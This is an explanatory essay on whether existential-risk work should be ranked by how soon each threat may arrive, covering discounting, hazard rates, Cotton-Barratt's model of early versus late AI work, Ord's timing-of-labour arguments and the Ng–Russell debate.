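# Should work on existential risk be ranked by how far away the threat is? Distance in time and the discounting of future lives

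## What is being ranked, and the ways a threat's distance can matter

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term in this sense in 2002, according to the essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Some of these could strike within a decade, while others may be a century or more away. The people and money available to work on them are limited, which raises the question of whether a threat's expected date should affect its priority.

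Extinction alone is not an adequate definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is premature extinction. Some catastrophes would also leave people alive. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support. She adds that some moral views do not count early extinction as a great loss. People who hold such views may still have reason to fear a permanent dictatorship.

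### Between threats, or between arrival dates

Ranking by date can mean comparing different threats, or comparing early and late arrival dates of the same threat. In the first case, a foundation with $10 million might choose between defences against an engineered pandemic and asteroid deflection, and its trustees could ask whether the nearer danger should take priority. The philosopher Toby Ord considers the second case in *Broad Timelines*, where he asks how to plan for AI when nobody knows when it will begin to have transformative effects. A research group that has already chosen to work on AI may still face a choice between a quick fix that helps only if the technology arrives within five years and a training programme that produces results in twenty.

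Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. The choice of which arrival date to prepare for depends on how likely each date is and on the effort's leverage, meaning how much it would improve the outcome if the threat arrived on that date. The right kind of work can also depend on the date. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives climate change as an example. If the climate did enormous damage within the next ten years, the likely cause would be an unforeseen feedback, because the warming from industrial emissions takes longer to build up. Someone worried about early damage would presumably study feedbacks, while someone worried about later damage would want to cut emissions.

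### When a threat strikes, when the losses fall, and when work has to begin

Even when a threat's arrival date is known, its distance is ambiguous. It can mean the time until the threat strikes or the time until the losses fall, and for an existential catastrophe most of the losses fall much later. In an ordinary disaster, such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the deaths on the day make up a large part of what was bad about it. With extinction, as Greaves points out, most of the loss is spread over the whole period in which humanity would otherwise have gone on living. If a catastrophe killed everyone in year 10, the deaths that year would be a small part of the total loss. A rule that gives less weight to later losses would therefore shrink most of the loss from a catastrophe next decade, as well as the loss from a distant one.

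Another measure of distance is the time left to begin useful work, which may be much shorter than the time until the threat arrives. Some work has serial depth, meaning that its stages must follow one another, so extra people cannot speed it up. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start on the next. Suppose that protection against a threat in year 100 took three stages of research of thirty years each. The first stage would have to begin by year 10. Work on a threat expected in year 30 that needed only two years of preparation could wait until year 28. Work on the more distant threat would therefore have to start eighteen years earlier.

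The thirty-year stages are made up for the sake of the arithmetic, though. Ord is less sure of serial depth than of any other timing effect on his list, and the examples he knew from the business literature lasted a couple of years at most.

### Threats with a date and threats without one

Some threats can't be placed at year 10 or year 100. A large asteroid, for example, is roughly as likely to hit the Earth in any one year as in any other. This is a state risk, one that people run for as long as they remain in a certain state, in this case living on a planet that asteroids can reach. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that such risks accumulate over time. An impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. For state risks, the sensible question is how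 soon to reduce the yearly danger, since every year of delay adds a year of exposure.

A transition risk, which some writers call a "step risk", comes from a single event and exists only while that event is under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model both kinds of risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and their 2025 slides of the same title give two examples of transition risk: work in a frontier virology laboratory, and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. This kind of threat does have a date, at least in principle, which is the day of the transition. Moving the date need not change the size of the danger. In what the economist Charles Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model, every risky experiment carries its own fixed chance of disaster, so scientists who run the experiment ten years earlier face the same chance.

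Some risks can be described as either transition risks or state risks. An engineered pandemic looks like a transition risk if we focus on the first laboratory able to build the pathogen, and like a state risk if we focus on the years afterwards, when many laboratories can build it. In the second description, the dangerous state has a starting date even though the pandemic has none.

Most of the total danger probably has a date, if the common view of the sources of risk is right. Natural risks are mostly state risks, and they are small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the chance of a natural existential catastrophe is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 8,700 a century. The estimate is based on the record of past natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species last. Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that the risks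 humanity poses to itself rose above this natural background only with the atomic bomb, and that he expects further risks from engineered pandemics and AI over the next hundred years. The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states. That inference is loose, since human-made risks such as a nuclear stand-off can also recur year after year.

### What a piece of work is worth

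For threats that do have a date, the basic comparison is a product of three numbers:

value of the work = *p* × *f* × *L*

Here *p* is the threat's unconditional probability, *f* is the share of that probability that the work removes, and *L* is what would be lost. The unconditional probability is the chance, judged from today, that humanity survives until the threat arrives and that the threat then destroys humanity's future. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving to year 100, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it did, the unconditional probability would be 4.5%.

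*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) works through the case of asteroids. It takes a 2007 estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million, so *p* is one in a million and *f* is one half. For *L* it uses 100 trillion, the expected number of future people if humanity has a one in a thousand chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion people in each century. The product is 50 million lives, at $400 a life. An asteroid impact is a state risk, but it can be given a probability like any other risk because the paper fixes the period at one century.

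A threat's distance could affect every factor. It could lower *p*, because humanity has to survive earlier threats before it can face a late one. It could lower *f*, because people know less about a distant threat's form, likelihood and remedies (Ord calls this nearsightedness) and because others will have decades to work on it. It could also raise *f* where there is still time for work that has to go through a long series of stages. And it could lower *L*, either because more generations live before a later catastrophe or because later losses count for less.

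The point about *f* involves neglectedness, which is how little work a problem will receive in total before a solution is needed. The less work it receives, the more one extra unit tends to achieve. A distant threat that hardly anyone works on today may therefore not be very neglected in this sense, if a large field will form before the solution is needed.

Suppose threat A has an unconditional probability of 1% of striking in year 10, and threat B has one of 5% of striking in year 100. Suppose also that the two are equally tractable, so that a given amount of work removes a tenth of either risk, and that nobody discounts anything. Work on A then reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points and work on B by 0.5, so B is about five times as important, although it is ten times as far off.

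The "about" covers two small corrections. The first lowers the value of averting A by roughly 5%, because people would still have to survive B. The second raises it, because averting A would also save the lives of everyone who would have lived between year 10 and year 100. At ten billion people a century, that is nine billion lives, less than a ten-thousandth of the 100 trillion. Neither correction is close to a factor of five. The value of averting B needs no reduction for the chance that A strikes first, because the 5% already allows for that. To rank A ahead of B, one would have to find a factor of five in what the work achieves or in how much later losses count.

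### Discount rates and the hazard rate

Economists give later benefits less weight for several reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. If ρ is 1%, a year of happy life beginning next year counts about 1% less than an equally happy year beginning now. Temporal neutrality is the view that ρ should be zero, so that equal welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.

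Consumption discounting applies to goods and money. Greaves and colleagues explain that a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years because people expect to be richer by then, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. They add that this reasoning does not apply to joy and sadness. Having a larger income does not make a later person's happiness less valuable.

The Ramsey formula, which takes its name from the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey, puts the two together:

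*r* = ρ + η*g*

In this formula, *r* is the yearly discount rate on consumption, *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) is how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, somebody twice as rich gains half as much from an extra pound, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. With illustrative values of 1% for ρ, 1.5 for η and 2% for *g*, the discount rate is 1% + (1.5 × 2%) = 4%, so the weight of a benefit halves about every eighteen years. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, also warns that the formula depends on strong assumptions, several of them about how welfare varies with consumption.

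The η*g* term applies to amounts of money, such as the cost of a deflection system or the economic output that a disaster would destroy. If *L* is a number of lives or an amount of welfare, only ρ applies.

The hazard rate, λ (lambda), is the yearly chance that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, given that it has survived so far. If λ stays constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). At 0.1% a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for "today" in one of their simulations, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. If the hazard rate never fell, catastrophe would eventually be certain. This is why people are interested in the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

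ρ and a constant λ have the same mathematical effect, since each reduces later amounts by a steady fraction every year. Economists often include the chance of extinction in the number they report as the discount rate on welfare. Mintz-Woo names Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change as the most famous case, and defends a broader version of the practice. But setting ρ at 1% is a moral judgement about how much a life in year 100 counts, while setting λ at 1% is an estimate of how likely anyone is to be alive then.

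## The case for putting nearer threats first

A person who sets ρ at zero, and so counts a life in year 100 as much as a life today, can still want to deal with the nearer threat first. Toby Ord defends that ordering in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. In chapter 6 he recommends prioritizing risks that are "soon, sudden and sharp", and he gives three reasons for putting sooner risks first.

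One reason to put nearer threats first is the division of labour between generations. People who live later can deal with later threats, but only people working now can deal with a threat that strikes in the next ten years. Ord also expects later risks to attract more resources, because humanity will be more powerful by then and more people will have noticed the danger. The remaining reason is nearsightedness. We can see fairly well what to do about an imminent danger, while work on a distant one is more likely to be misdirected. Someone who set out in 1920 to protect the world of 2020 would not have known about nuclear weapons, and might have spent a career working against poison gas. The EA Forum entry on timing also relies on nearsightedness and the division of labour.

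These three reasons concern what an hour of work achieves, the factor *f* in the formula *p* × *f* × *L*, and don't imply that later lives matter less. If people understood the later threat as well as the nearer one, and were going to do no further work on it, the reasons would no longer apply. Someone with a positive rate of pure time preference would still count the later catastrophe as the smaller loss.

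A sudden risk is one whose damage unfolds quickly. Climate change is slow enough for voters and governments to react along the way, whereas a fast-spreading pandemic may catch them unprepared. A sharp risk is one that probably comes without warning shots, which are smaller disasters of the same kind that would alarm people in time. Neither property depends on the date, since a pandemic in year 100 can be as sudden as one in year 10. But they matter to Ord for a similar reason: other people are less likely to deal with such threats before it is too late.

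How soon a threat may arrive, then, is mostly a sign of how much work it will receive and how well people can aim that work. This makes soonness awkward to use as a separate criterion. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list drawn up by a group of critical readers, includes the case where one risk scores higher on importance, tractability and neglectedness while another is sooner. The readers found no guidance in the chapter on how to trade these off. A separate criterion also risks double counting. Someone who marks a distant threat down because a large field will form around it, and again because it is distant, has used the same fact twice.

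One way to avoid this is to put the reasons into a formula, as Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt did in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), five years before Ord's book came out. He argues that, all else being equal, we should prefer to work on risks that might come early. His argument needs only three premises: we don't know when we will have to face each risk, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will work on these risks in future.

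### Why an extra year of work is worth less on a crowded problem

The argument is about problems that people either solve in time or don't. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* compares them to Fermat's last theorem. Completing 99 of a proof's 100 steps is worth far less than completing all of them if nobody else finds the last one. Fermat could not have known whether the proof needed another six months of effort or more than three centuries.

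A problem's difficulty is the amount of work it needs. For many research problems, nobody can estimate this even to within a factor of ten. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay that Cotton-Barratt draws on for this step, gives a rough test for such cases: no tenfold range of difficulty, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should hold more than 30% of the probability. Someone this uncertain has little reason to think one tenfold range much more likely than the next, at least in the middle of the plausible span, so the essay treats these ranges as equally likely, as an approximation.

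Suppose the problem would take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with a 25% chance that the true figure lies in each of the four tenfold ranges in that span. A total of 100 researcher-years would then have a 25% chance of solving the problem, 1,000 would have a 50% chance, and 10,000 a 75% chance. The chance of success is linear in the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance.

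Raising the chance of success from 25% to 50% takes 900 extra researcher-years, and raising it from 50% to 75% takes 9,000. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth about a tenth as much on a problem that will receive ten times as much work. In general, if a problem receives *x* researcher-years in total, the chance that one more makes the difference is proportional to 1/*x*. In this example it is 1/(9.2*x*), where 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. An extra year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 and 0.011 points when the total is 1,000.

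As with neglectedness, *x* covers all the work that people will have done by the time they need the solution. A year of research today usually puts later researchers one year further along rather than solving the problem immediately. It makes the difference only if the whole effort would otherwise have fallen just short.

A unit of work is also worth less when the difficulty of the problem is more uncertain, because a wider range leaves less probability at any one point. Cotton-Barratt leaves this out of his simple formula because the correction is small. If the difficulty of one problem is uncertain across six orders of magnitude and that of another across three, the correction is a factor of two.

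The 1/*x* rule fails where people know roughly what a solution costs. Building a $20 billion asteroid deflection system is more like a construction project than like proving Fermat's theorem. The first $10 billion deflects nothing by itself, and the last billion, which completes the system, is worth a great deal. Cotton-Barratt advises modelling the difficulty directly in such cases.

The rule also fails at the ends of the plausible span, which matters for very near threats. In the example above, less than 10 researcher-years of work has no chance of success. If a threat is so close that people can complete only five researcher-years, adding a sixth achieves nothing, however neglected the problem is. Less time makes each unit of work more valuable only while there is still enough time to succeed.

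### Early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt's main application is to AI. He asks how to divide safety work between an early and a late arrival. These are two arrival dates for one threat, but the appendix to his paper gives the same formula for any two risks. In the early problem, S, people first face roughly human-level general AI within twenty years, or by about 2035. In the late problem, L (not the loss *L* from the earlier formula), they first face it during the fifty years after that. He leaves out later arrivals because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them.

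The value of a little extra work on S is

*v*(S) = *p*(S) × *m*(S)

where *p*(S) is the probability that people will face problem S, and *m*(S) is the probability that the extra unit of work solves it. The 1/*x* rule gives a value for *m*, up to a constant that cancels when we compare the two problems:

*m*(S) = *n*(S) / *r*(S)

Here *r*(S) is the total work that S will have received when people need the solution, in the worlds where AI does come soon, so it plays the part of *x*. The factor *n*(S) is an allowance for nearsightedness. It measures how useful a unit of work is now compared with a unit that people do when the problem is almost upon them. Writing the same two equations for L and dividing gives

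*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

A result above 1 favours work on early AI. The last ratio has L on top because more total work makes each unit worth less. The date affects the result only through the three ratios, so the formula avoids the double counting described above.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked, to see what the formula implies. The last row of the table comes from a second model, described next.

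| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Probability of facing the early problem against the late one | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(S)/*n*(L) | Usefulness of present work on each | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S) | Total work on the late problem against the early one | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(L)/*h*(S) | Past work on the late problem against the early one | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

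The medians of the first three ratios multiply to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. A unit of work aimed at early arrival therefore came out more than three times as valuable as one aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival looked less than a quarter as likely. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the expectation that the late problem would receive ten times as much work.

### If present work attracts more work

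The calculation so far assumes that nothing done today changes the amount of future work. Cotton-Barratt doesn't believe this. Researchers train students, publish results and persuade funders, so a year of work now may lead to many more years of work later. He therefore builds a growth model with the opposite assumption, that future work depends entirely on work done today.

In the growth model, the total work done on each problem grows exponentially because new work is proportional to past work. If someone raises the total by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. Under the logarithmic rule, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 100,000 researcher-years. It therefore no longer matters whether the deadline is ten or sixty years away, and the earlier problem loses the advantage of having less time.

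What counts instead is how much one extra unit adds to the existing stock of work. If people have done *h* units so far, one more raises the stock by a fraction 1/*h*, and so

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. The calculation no longer includes nearsightedness, presumably because most of the value now comes from the later work that an early unit of work brings about, and the people doing that later work will see the problem more clearly.

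Sustained exponential growth is a strong assumption. A field of 100 researchers that grew by 20% a year for sixty years would end with more than five million. Ord, in his 2014 essay on the timing of labour, expects growth to level off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to recruit. Cotton-Barratt agrees that the assumption is probably unrealistic and says that it favours the late problem. He also assumes that work on one problem never helps with the other, and he isn't sure which way that biases the result. In practice, someone who enters the field to prepare for early AI may well still be working in it if AI arrives late.

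Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions, and he thinks the truth lies somewhere between them. But a ratio between 0.66 and 3.3 could favour either problem. His firmest conclusion is that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. He adds that work on late AI is useful mainly for the people and attention it attracts, and that anyone doing it should choose projects accordingly. He says only that the models "weakly suggest" more focus on early AI.

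He supports that conclusion with a guess about which way people err when they have no model. People like dangers to be close and concrete, which could lead them to do too much about early AI. They also hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that has a 99% chance of seeming afterwards to have wasted the time. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the fear of looking silly is the stronger influence and keeps people away from work on early scenarios. But he also sees a risk that a large, confident effort built around early AI could discredit the whole subject if AI didn't arrive on schedule.

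### How much weight the estimates can bear

The estimates come from a handful of colleagues at one institute. The eight people who estimated the probabilities had discussed the question first, so their answers are not independent. The other ratios have five estimates each, made without discussion, and hardly anyone had studied these quantities before. The first formula gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each ratio and about 150 with the highest. Perhaps nobody held either combination of views, but changing just the estimate of relative total work from 10 to 1.4, the lowest given, reverses the result, lowering it from 3.3 to about 0.46.

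With the other inputs held at their medians, early AI comes out ahead as long as the late problem will receive at least a little over three times as much work as the early one. Four of the five estimates are above that ratio, so the direction of the result depends less on the exact estimate than its size does. Five informal guesses are still a weak basis for directing anyone's career.

Uncertainty about how much work a later threat will receive makes extra work on it more valuable than a single best guess would suggest. If *r* is the amount of work the threat receives, the value of an extra unit depends on the expected value of 1/*r*, which Cotton-Barratt warns is different from one divided by the expected value of *r*. Suppose a later threat is equally likely to receive 10 units of work or 1,000. The average is 505, which makes the threat look well covered. But the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000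 is about 0.05, the same as if people were certain to do only 20 units. The chance that future people neglect the threat therefore matters far more than the chance that they work on it heavily. So the argument that later people can handle later threats depends on some confidence that they will do the work, as well as on a large expected amount of it.

The result also depends on how fast returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt notes at the end of his appendix. If the value of an extra unit of work fell with the square root of total work instead of with the total itself, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the ratio would be 1.04, almost a tie. With no diminishing returns, the ratio would be 0.33, making work on late AI three times as valuable.

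The probability estimates are also out of date. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Ord puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. His threshold is somewhat different, but on a forecast like his, arrival by 2035 is about as likely as arrival in the following fifty years, rather than a fifth as likely. If only this changed, the first formula would give 15 and the growth model 3, and both would favour early AI.

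It isn't the only change, since many more people prepare for early AI now than in 2015, which raises *r*(S) and *h*(S). Ord still recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, because the world would be least prepared then. But he thinks the professionals already working on the subject hedge strongly this way, and he worries that some may be overdoing it. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, Ord accepts that work on early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected but rejects blanket advice to do only what pays off soon.

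### What would put threat A ahead of threat B

The same formula applies to the two threats from the previous section, A (a 1% risk in year 10) and B (a 5% risk in year 100). B was about five times as important there, assuming that a given amount of work removes a tenth of either risk. Diminishing returns change that assumption, because removing a tenth of the risk may take far more work if thousands of people are already working on the threat.

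The ratio of the probabilities is 0.2. If present work is equally well aimed at both threats, A comes first only if B will receive more than five times as much total work. If present work on A is 1.5 times as well aimed, the threshold falls to about 3.3 times. Using 1% and 5% assumes that the two threats are equally likely to be fatal once they arrive, because Cotton-Barratt's *p* is the chance of facing a problem, not the chance of catastrophe.

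Whether B will receive five times as much work as A depends on how effort changes over time. If the same number of people work on each threat every year, starting now, B gets a hundred years of work and A gets ten. Because B is only five times as probable, work on A is then twice as valuable. With equal and constant effort, the value of work on a threat is proportional to its probability divided by the years remaining, so a threat ten times as distant has to be more than ten times as probable to come first. If effort on both threats grows by 2% a year, B receives about 29 times as much work as A, and work on A is nearly six times as valuable.

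Past work can reverse this. The total *r* includes work already done, and a near threat may have an old, well-staffed field. Suppose researchers have already put the equivalent of twenty years at the present pace into A and nothing into B. If effort then stays constant, A's total is thirty years of work and B's is a hundred. The ratio is 3.3, below the threshold of five, so B comes first even though it is ninety years further off.

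A large enough difference in probability has the same effect. If B's probability were 20% instead of 5%, B would have to receive more than twenty times as much work as A for A to come first. That would not happen if effort stayed constant, but it would if effort grew by 2% a year.

Preparation time is harder to fit into the formula, which treats work in year 90 as a substitute for work in year 5, because this is not true of problems with serial depth. If B needed the three thirty-year stages of the earlier example, a thousand researchers who arrived in year 60 could not make up for a first stage that nobody had started by year 10. The relevant work on B is then the work begun in the next ten years, and the fact that many people may join later is no reason to neglect B now. If no more people start on B in that time than work on A, the ratio of relevant work falls to about 1, and work on B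 is again five times as valuable.

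## The case for early work on a distant and speculative threat

The usual argument for working on a distant threat begins with the size of the loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave its best-known illustration in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. At today's population of eight billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more, so he can't have been counting only the deaths in the war. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants could live on for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years, but the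 second war would prevent all of those later lives.

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes this passage and estimates how many future lives are at stake. If the Earth can sustain a billion people for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom's totals are far larger when he includes space settlement and minds that run on computers.

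The argument has four premises:

1. An existential catastrophe would take away the lives or the prospects of all later generations, as well as harming the people alive at the time.
2. Those generations would probably be very numerous, and their lives would on the whole be good.
3. A life counts the same whenever somebody lives it.
4. People can lower the probability of such a catastrophe, at least slightly.

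Even a slight reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe is therefore worth a great deal. This is almost as true if the catastrophe would come in year 100, because the people who live before then are a tiny share of everyone who could ever live.

### What $100 buys

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantify the argument by estimating what a donation achieves. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill take to begin about a century from now. They compare their estimates with the effect of handing out mosquito nets in malarial regions, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

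They put the risk that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next hundred years at 1 in 22,000, the average of the two lower figures from a 2017 paper that used three methods. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1% of its value, or 1 in 2.2 million. Each $100 spent would therefore lower the probability of extinction by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The last step is to multiply by the expected number of future lives, for which they use three estimates. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts a million years, with ten billion people living in each century. A one in a billion chance of settling the solar system would give the middle estimate, 10¹⁸. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows more for space settlement and digital minds. The pandemic spending therefore saves about 0.02 lives per $100 on the lowest estimate, 200 on the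 middle one and 200 million on the main one.

They make similar calculations for asteroids and AI:

| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

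With 10¹⁴ future lives, the pandemic spending does slightly worse than mosquito nets and the early asteroid survey only twice as well. Only the AI figure beats the nets by a wide margin on all three estimates, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports these numbers. If both were 0.001%, the result with 10¹⁴ lives would fall from 100 lives to 0.001, well below the nets, though they consider that combination unreasonable. David Thorstad instead disputes the number of future lives. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he argues that if the risk is high in every century, humanity probably has only a short future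 to lose.

None of these estimates depends on when in the century the catastrophe would happen, so an AI catastrophe in year 5 counts the same as one in year 95.

### Why a large loss is not yet a reason to start now

Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million on threat B, which may strike in year 100, either now or in year 60. In the formula *p* × *f* × *L*, the probability and the loss are the same for both options, so the better choice depends only on *f*, the share of the risk that the money removes. The size of the loss is why the foundation should care about B, but it doesn't affect when to spend the money, because making *L* a thousand times larger makes both options a thousand times more valuable.

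Waiting could also leave them with more to spend. Greaves and MacAskill themselves suggest a fund that invests its money until it finds a good opportunity to help the far future. They note that shares and housing returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015, though they expect lower returns in future. Later trustees might also misuse the money, a risk they consider pessimistic to put at 2% a year. With a 5% return and a 2% yearly risk of losing everything, $1 million would have an expected value of about $5.6 million after sixty years. Such funds sometimes last. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out over two centuries, and by 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million.

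The argument for starting now therefore needs a fifth premise, that early work achieves something later work could not, or could achieve only with far more resources.

### What early work can do that later work cannot

Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour offers four reasons to believe this premise, and one reason to wait.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance what work will be useful. Ord imagines somebody who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more than research. Waiting would have let her choose better. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. They would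 probably not have thought of speeding up science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

Course setting, which means finding and correcting mistakes of direction, favours early work because a mistake grows while people keep acting on it. If a movement is training hundreds of specialists in one risk when it needs people who can turn to any of several, each year of delay adds another class of people with the wrong training. Self-improvement also favours early work because its benefits last. A researcher who learns statistics at 22 can use it for forty years, and an organisation that becomes better run or gains political influence can also benefit for a long time.

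Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can yield much more. Ord thinks that an extra hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

Of the four considerations, only serial depth favours doing the research itself early. The other three favour preparing for later research, so his case for an early start is mostly a case for recruiting, training, raising money and choosing a direction.

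He writes that it is "quite plausible" that specific research now is worth less than a tenth of the same research later, while labour that produces growth or improves the direction could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to an hour of later research, the value of an hour's work today could vary by a factor of a hundred depending on which kind of work it is.

That is enough to reverse the ranking of threats A and B. With equal tractability and no discounting, B was about five times as important as A. If research on B is worth only a tenth as much now as it will be later, and research on A has its full value, research on A is twice as valuable. But if someone spends the time building a field that will work on B, and this multiplies the value of that time by ten, work on B is fifty times as valuable. The multipliers are Ord's judgements, not derived from data. Cotton-Barratt's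 model of the following year favours direct work more than Ord's does, because it allows for the threat arriving early.

Ord makes some exceptions. Early research may be the only way to find out whether a risk is credible, it can make the subject respectable enough for universities to study, and it helps sustain a movement whose members might otherwise find the cause too abstract. These exceptions are reasonable but rather broad. A group could use one of them to justify almost any favourite research programme, unless it said beforehand what it expected to learn or whom it expected to attract.

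### The asteroid of 2069 and overpopulation on Mars

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has denied that early work on AI risk achieves anything. In 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that centuries from now Mars might be crowded and polluted, with people dying there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and he didn't know how to work on it productively.

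In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start worrying depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution takes to prepare. In his example, if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency programme at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they needed.

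Both men accept that a disaster in the distant future would matter. Ng does not discount his Martians' deaths for being in the future. They disagree about the fifth premise, whether anyone can do useful work now. Russell's example gives a good reason to start early when the preparation time is unknown, but it leaves out the difficulty Ng complains of. The astronomers know what the object is, where it will be and roughly what would stop it, so nearsightedness hardly affects them. Ng claims that people thinking about dangerous AI have no comparably clear target.

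Russell's second reply meets this claim better. Companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable, whereas nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought about what people will breathe there. The danger then comes from a project already under way, which the people running it can change. Russell wants them to stop building systems that pursue a fixed objective specified in advance, because people can't specify everything they care about. In Ord's terms this change is course setting, and it becomes harder as more of the field adopts fixed objectives.

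Ng and Russell also disagreed about the date, though perhaps they disagree less now than in 2015. According to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), Ng expects artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, to be decades away, and the asteroid in Russell's analogy was fifty years away.

### When the chance of making a difference is tiny

If the loss is large enough, even the smallest chance of preventing it seems to justify any sacrifice. Jim Holt, who reviewed Toby Ord's *The Precipice* for The New York Review of Books, agrees with Ord that we shouldn't discount the far future. But he fears that people who count all of it at full value will become "moral slaves to that future". They would worry less about climate change, which will do great harm without killing everyone, and more about any threat that could conceivably cause extinction.

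Greaves and MacAskill discuss a pure case of the problem, a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the certain option, but someone who chooses it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it recommends such gambles however small the probability.

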